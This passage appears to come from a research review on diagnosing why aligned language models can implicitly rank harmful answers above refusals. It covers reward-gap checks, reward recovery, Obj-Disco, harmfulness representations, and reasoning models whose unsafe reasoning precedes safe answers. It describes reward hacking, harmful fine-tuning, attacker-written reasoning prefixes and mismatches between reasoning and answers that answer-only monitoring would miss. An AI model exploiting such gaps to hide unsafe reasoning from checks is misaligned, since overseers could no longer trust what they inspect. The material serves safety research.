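Researchers could paraphrase both responses many times and average the gap. If training rewarded the content of the harmful answer, the average should stay negative, though the gap may be positive for some wordings because implicit rewards depend on wording even when the labels are consistent. If the original wording caused the negative gap, the average should be positive.

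A related option is to sample many answers from both models and count how often each model refuses and complies. Suppose the reference model refuses 30% of the time, the aligned model refuses 95% of the time, and both comply otherwise. The log-odds of refusing rise from −0.85 to 2.94, so the gap between refusals and compliant answers is 3.8. This figure doesn't depend on the wording or length of any one response, but it can only be calculated when both kinds of answer are common enough to appear in the samples.

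Matching lengths means comparing a short refusal with a short harmful answer, and a long refusal with a long harmful answer. If training rewarded harm, the refusal should score lower in both comparisons, so the gap should stay negative. If length caused the negative gap, the gap should become positive once the lengths match. But a positive gap wouldn't prove that the original measurement was at fault, because the reward model may really reward length. In that case the objective was still wrong, since it ranked long harmful answers above short refusals.

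Changing the reference model shifts the gap by the difference between the two reference models' log-odds, and the shift is the same for every aligned model. If the gap is negative only because of a poor reference, it should turn positive when measured against the checkpoint where safety training began. If preference training rewarded harm, the gap should be negative when measured against the checkpoint just before preference training. A developer with checkpoints from every stage could split the total gap by stage and see where the harmful answer became relatively more likely.

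Excluding the opening tokens means adding up the log-ratios from, say, the sixth token onwards. If learning was shallow, little of the gap should remain. However, a model can also learn a wrong objective shallowly, because Lyu and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on which response the labels favour. It therefore helps to check the sign of the opening tokens' contribution too, which on a plain harmful request should be positive if training rewarded refusals and negative if it rewarded compliance.

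Finally, researchers could ask the model which of the two answers is better. A model that has learned the intended ranking should choose the refusal. But a model trained to comply might choose the refusal too, since a model can identify an answer as harmful and still give it.

| Check | Wrong objective | Bad generalisation | Shallow learning | Misleading measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase both responses | Negative on average | Negative or near zero on average | Changes mainly when the opening changes | Positive on average if wording was the cause |
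| Match the lengths | Negative, unless training rewarded length itself | Little change | Positive for short answers to plain requests | Positive if length was the cause |
| Use the checkpoint before safety training as the reference | Negative | Negative or near zero | Positive on plain requests, near zero on adversarial ones | Positive if the reference was the cause |
| Exclude the opening tokens | Opening negative, the rest negative or near zero | Both parts negative or near zero | Opening positive on plain requests, the rest near zero | No clear prediction |
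| Ask the model to judge | Either answer | The refusal, if the model recognises the harm | The refusal | The refusal |

To cleanly separate a wrong objective from bad generalisation, which none of these checks does, researchers would need to change the prompt and look at the labels. If the gap is negative even on prompts that training covered, and the labels there favoured the harmful answer, the objective was wrong. If the gap is positive on those prompts and negative only on unfamiliar ones, the model generalised badly.

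The closest existing tests on harmful prompts do not cover most of the table. Xie and colleagues replaced the reference model, but they recorded how often their prompts succeeded, not how many gaps changed sign. Their backdoor test rules out length as the cause of the rise in the misspecification rate, but not as the cause of any single negative gap. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence at each position of harmful answers, not how much each position contributes to the reward gap. Razin and colleagues ran their paraphrase tests on general chat and questions of agreement, not on harmful prompts. In the work closest to the judging check, researchers asked models about harmful requests but did not ask them to compare two answers.

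### Recovering the objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward from an agent's behaviour. The log-ratio formula is a simple example, but some versions don't need log-probabilities.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, train a separate network to recognise the aligned model's work. For each prompt, the network sees one response from the aligned model and several from the model as it was before alignment. It gives each response a score, and training pushes the aligned model's response towards the top. With only two responses, $a$ and $b$, one from each model, the probability that $a$ came from the aligned model is

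$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(b|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b|x)}\right).$$

A perfectly trained network must therefore give $a$ and $b$ scores that differ by exactly the difference in their implicit rewards. If $a$ is a refusal and $b$ is a harmful answer, this difference is the reward gap. The method could in principle estimate the gap for a closed model if outsiders could also sample from the earlier model. Because the network scores the whole response from a single vector, as an explicit reward model does, its scores may depend less on wording than the log-ratios do.

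Beigi and colleagues tested the method on models trained with known rewards. The recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher. New models trained on the recovered rewards won close to half of their comparisons with the originals. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many different rewards can produce the same model, and aim only to find one that explains the change in behaviour.

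They also split the recovered reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. They flagged a feature if it added much more reward on known examples of reward hacking than it usually did. The flagged features identified hacked responses with a precision above 90%. The method could help show whether a harmful answer scores highly for its length, its detail or its compliance. But it needs known examples of the problem, and the safety problem in these tests was excessive refusal, the opposite of ranking a harmful answer too high.

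Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, studied a case closer to harmful answers. They used reinforcement learning to make two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. They then trained a recovered reward to score non-toxic text above toxic text, with a larger penalty for ranking a pair in the wrong order. The recovered reward classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

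The recovered rewards were also good enough to train with. When the original models were trained again using them, the smaller model's toxicity ratio on one set of prompts fell from 0.056 to 0.041, compared with 0.042 under the original reward. On the same prompts, the larger model's ratio fell from 0.068 to 0.061 under either reward.

The recovered rewards would not necessarily reveal a mistake in the original reward, because the method always treated the non-toxic text as preferred, which supplied much of the answer in advance. They even matched the toxicity labels slightly better than the original reward did. This is welcome if the aim is a less toxic model, but an auditor wants a recovered reward to reproduce the original's errors, since a method that corrects them could make a misspecified reward look sound.

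Joselowitz and colleagues also show that behaviour only loosely constrains the reward. They saved a copy of the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of the copies classified toxicity about equally well but assigned rewards quite differently. Some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the version that suits a task, but it is a problem for anyone trying to establish what training actually rewarded.

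### Describing the objective in words

A recovered reward is still a network that outputs numbers. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to describe the objective in plain language. Their method, Obj-Disco, takes checkpoints saved throughout training and the scores from the reward that guided it. It builds a short list of objectives as follows:

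1. Find prompts where the objectives found so far predict the reward badly.
2. Show another language model how the responses to these prompts changed during training, and ask it to suggest what training was encouraging.
3. Keep the suggestion that most improves the prediction of the reward.
4. Check that several language models can score responses for this objective consistently, and that the scores follow a regular trend during training.
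5. Repeat until the list reaches a chosen length.

A simple function, such as a weighted sum, then combines the objectives into a reward. To test whether the list captures what training rewarded, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin train a new model on this reward and calculate its Model-Fit:

$$\text{Model-Fit} = \frac{\text{average original reward of the new model's responses}}{\text{average original reward of the originally aligned model's responses}}.$$

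A value near 1 means the new model earns about as much of the original reward as the model trained directly on that reward. The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on summaries, dialogue, general instructions and a mixed dataset that included safety. Obj-Disco consistently scored above 0.9, unlike the two simpler methods it was compared with.

This is a stronger test than checking whether the objectives sound reasonable, but the ratio is hard to interpret alone. Suppose responses average a reward of 8 before alignment and 10 after it. A new model that learned nothing would still have a Model-Fit of 0.8. Adding 10 to every reward would raise this to 0.9 without changing the ranking of responses. The comparison with other methods is more informative, because they have the same baseline.

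The human study of Obj-Disco had more modest results. Participants saw a response from the originally aligned model and chose the most similar of four others. They chose the Obj-Disco model's response most often, but only 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% and 16.7% for models trained with the two simpler methods and 20.6% for the model before alignment.

#### A helpfulness reward that favours permissiveness

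In the case study most relevant to harmful prompts, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin trained a dialogue model with a public reward model meant to promote helpfulness. In one run, Obj-Disco described the reward with three objectives: more specific and clear advice (weight 0.35), longer responses (0.27), and more permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08).

If these weights describe a simple sum, we can apply them to the fake ID request. Suppose the forging instructions score 0.9 for specificity, 0.8 for length and 1 for permissiveness, and the refusal scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The instructions total 0.61 and the refusal totals 0.10, a lead of 0.51. Without the permissiveness objective, the instructions would still lead by 0.43. So a reward could favour a harmful answer mostly because the answer is long and specific. Such a reward would be a wrong objective even though it works through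 surface features, and the reward gap alone wouldn't distinguish it from a reward for harm.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin repeated the search 34 times, and Obj-Disco listed a misaligned objective in 59% of the runs. A method limited to 15 objectives written in advance did so in 44%, and the other methods in at most 24%. The improvement is useful for auditors, but a single run would still miss the problem about two times in five. Saved checkpoints also seem to help. The full method found the critical problem in three of four trials, while a version that used only the first and last models found it in one of four.

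Obj-Disco needs the training checkpoints and an explicit reward, so it is mainly a tool for developers. It explains the reward used in training, whereas Xie and colleagues' gap describes the finished model. Applying both to the same harmful prompts could show whether a negative gap was already in the reward or appeared only when the model learned from it.

### Whether models represent harm separately from refusal

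The model's internal activity is another source of evidence. A model that complies with a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and complied anyway, and the gap is the same in both cases.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared hidden states (the vectors a model computes at each token) at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that chat software adds after the request.

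At the end of the request, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it accepted looked more like those of harmful requests it refused. After the formatting tokens, they looked more like those of harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The model therefore seems to represent whether a request is harmful first, and whether to refuse it slightly later. Leaving out the formatting tokens also lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

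To test whether these representations affect behaviour, Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness vector, the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. They calculated a refusal vector in a similar way from refused and accepted requests. Adding either vector to Llama 3's hidden states made it refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of the time with the harmfulness vector and 100% with the refusal vector. The harmfulness vector had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

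They then asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal vector left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two vectors do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal vector doesn't change the model's judgement of harm, because a vector that promotes refusal would push the answer towards "No" whatever the model judged.

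#### What this implies for the four explanations

Zhao and colleagues turned the first representation into a harmfulness score, which is positive if the hidden states are closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. Among the harmful requests that each model accepted, the score was positive for 94% in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. When Llama 2 complied, it had usually represented the request as harmful, as one would expect if refusal training had failed to make it act on that information. The other two models often seem to have failed to recognize the harm in the first place.

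The results also varied with the type of adversarial prompt. Some prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness score high, while prompts that used persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness score. Negative gaps on adversarial prompts may therefore have different causes, even within one model.

In the most useful experiment for the judging check, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. The training signal was wrong by design, and the models still represented the requests as harmful. A model could therefore correctly say that an answer is harmful and still have learned a reward for giving it.

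In the same experiment, Zhao and colleagues report similar results for the refusal representation, although the models had started to comply. This is puzzling, because a measure of refusal should have changed with the behaviour. Perhaps fine-tuning acted later, when the model turned these representations into words. That would fit shallow learning, but it would also mean that hidden states before the response don't capture everything that training changed.

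### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

Reasoning models add a complication because their reasoning and final answer can disagree about safety. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They call such a mismatch "deceptive", but their measure doesn't involve any intent to deceive.

They counted reasoning as safe if the model recognised the harm in a sentence and used this to refuse, stop or change course, or if an automated safety classifier classified the whole trace as harmless. They used the same classifier on the final answer. The table shows their results for 313 harmful requests. In the last column, an attacker wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning.

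| Model | Reasoning with a safety-aware sentence | Safe answers | Mismatches | Mismatches under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 89.1% | 99.4% | 5.8% | 37.4% |
| DS-LLaMA3-8B | 49.8% | 53.0% | 23.6% | 28.8% |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 99.4% | 2.6% | 33.2% |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | 65.8% | 61.0% | 26.2% | 25.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 99.0% | 100% | 0% | 1.6% |

Gemma is the clearest example of the problem. Under attack, only 52.1% of its reasoning traces contained a safety-aware sentence, but 97.4% of its answers were safe, so someone who checked only the answers would find almost nothing wrong. On a second set of 500 harmful requests, Gemma's mismatch rate was 20.8% even without an attack.

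For DS-Qwen2-14B without an attack, Zhou and colleagues' figures imply that safe reasoning led to an unsafe answer more often than unsafe reasoning led to a safe one, although they describe the latter as the more common mismatch. At least 65.8% of the model's reasoning counted as safe, compared with 61.0% of its answers. The scoring rule may partly explain this gap, because one safety-aware sentence is enough for the reasoning to count as safe, even if the model goes on to justify complying.

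They attribute the mismatches to training that rewards only the final answer. To support this, they compared hidden states for harmful and harmless requests just before the reasoning and just before the answer. The two kinds of request were much easier to tell apart just before the answer. That fits their explanation, but a simpler one is that the model has normally written out its reasoning by then, so it has more text from which to tell the requests apart.

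For the reward gap, the difficulty is that a reasoning model can reach the same answer in many ways. The probability of an answer $y$ is a sum over every possible reasoning trace $c$:

$$\pi(y|x) = \sum_{c} \pi(c|x)\,\pi(y|x,c).$$

Suppose a model reasons safely in 60% of its responses and unsafely in the other 40%. It refuses in 99% of the responses with safe reasoning and 90% of those with unsafe reasoning. Overall, it refuses 95% of the time, but its reasoning and answer disagree in 37% of responses. Two models with these refusal rates could reason very differently and have the same gap between final answers.

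Researchers can't sum over every possible reasoning trace, so they would have to fix one trace and compare the answers that follow it, or score the reasoning and answer together. The first method tests whether the model refuses after that particular reasoning. In the second, the reasoning dominates the total score because it is long. A reward for final answers could be correct in every case and still leave harmful reasoning largely unchanged, because it scores only the answers.

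### Whether a reward amounts to a goal

Mathematically, a negative gap means only that the model's probabilities changed as if training had favoured the harmful answer, which is not enough to conclude that the model wants to give that answer.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to a reward, and that this doesn't usually produce an agent whose main aim is reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is dealing with rubbish when the rewards come, so training strengthens its habits of finding and moving rubbish. It may later learn that the button produces the reward, but it has no history of acting to get the button pressed, so it has no particular motive to press it.

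Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek the goal. In the same way, labels that favour refusing harmful requests could train a model to recognise harm, to react to certain words, or to open with "I cannot" in familiar situations. All three would earn the same reward on the training prompts but would lead to different responses on new ones.

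Turner limits his argument to methods that directly reinforce the agent's own actions, including PPO, the algorithm behind much early chat-model training. He says he hadn't analysed what happens when the agent starts as a pretrained language model. This gap is important because such a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards. He accepts that training can strengthen an agent's existing tendency to act for the sake of reward, and a language model could start out with some version of that tendency.

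Other writers think Turner understates how often reward is the goal. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to Turner, cites Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The case is strongest for an agent that plans by predicting how much reward each option will bring. Turner grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would seek reward above everything else.

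Part of the disagreement is about what "goal" means. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success used to train it. That measure shapes a model during training but plays no part in how the model chooses its words afterwards. Both sides can therefore agree that training optimised for reward while disagreeing about what the finished model is trying to do.

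Turner asks whether an agent will value the reward signal that trained it. The implicit reward need not have been a training signal at all, since researchers calculate it afterwards from two sets of probabilities. On Turner's view, it is best read as a rough record of what training strengthened and weakened. This makes it useful for studying training, but it doesn't show whether the model pursues any goal.

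Evidence of a goal would have to come from behaviour across different situations, because models with and without the goal could give the same forging instructions and show the same gap between two fixed answers to one prompt. Suppose a user follows the instructions but makes a mistake. A model that aimed at a successful forgery would tend to point out the mistake, ask for missing details, and find another method if the first one failed. A model that had only become more likely to continue a harmful text might do none of this.
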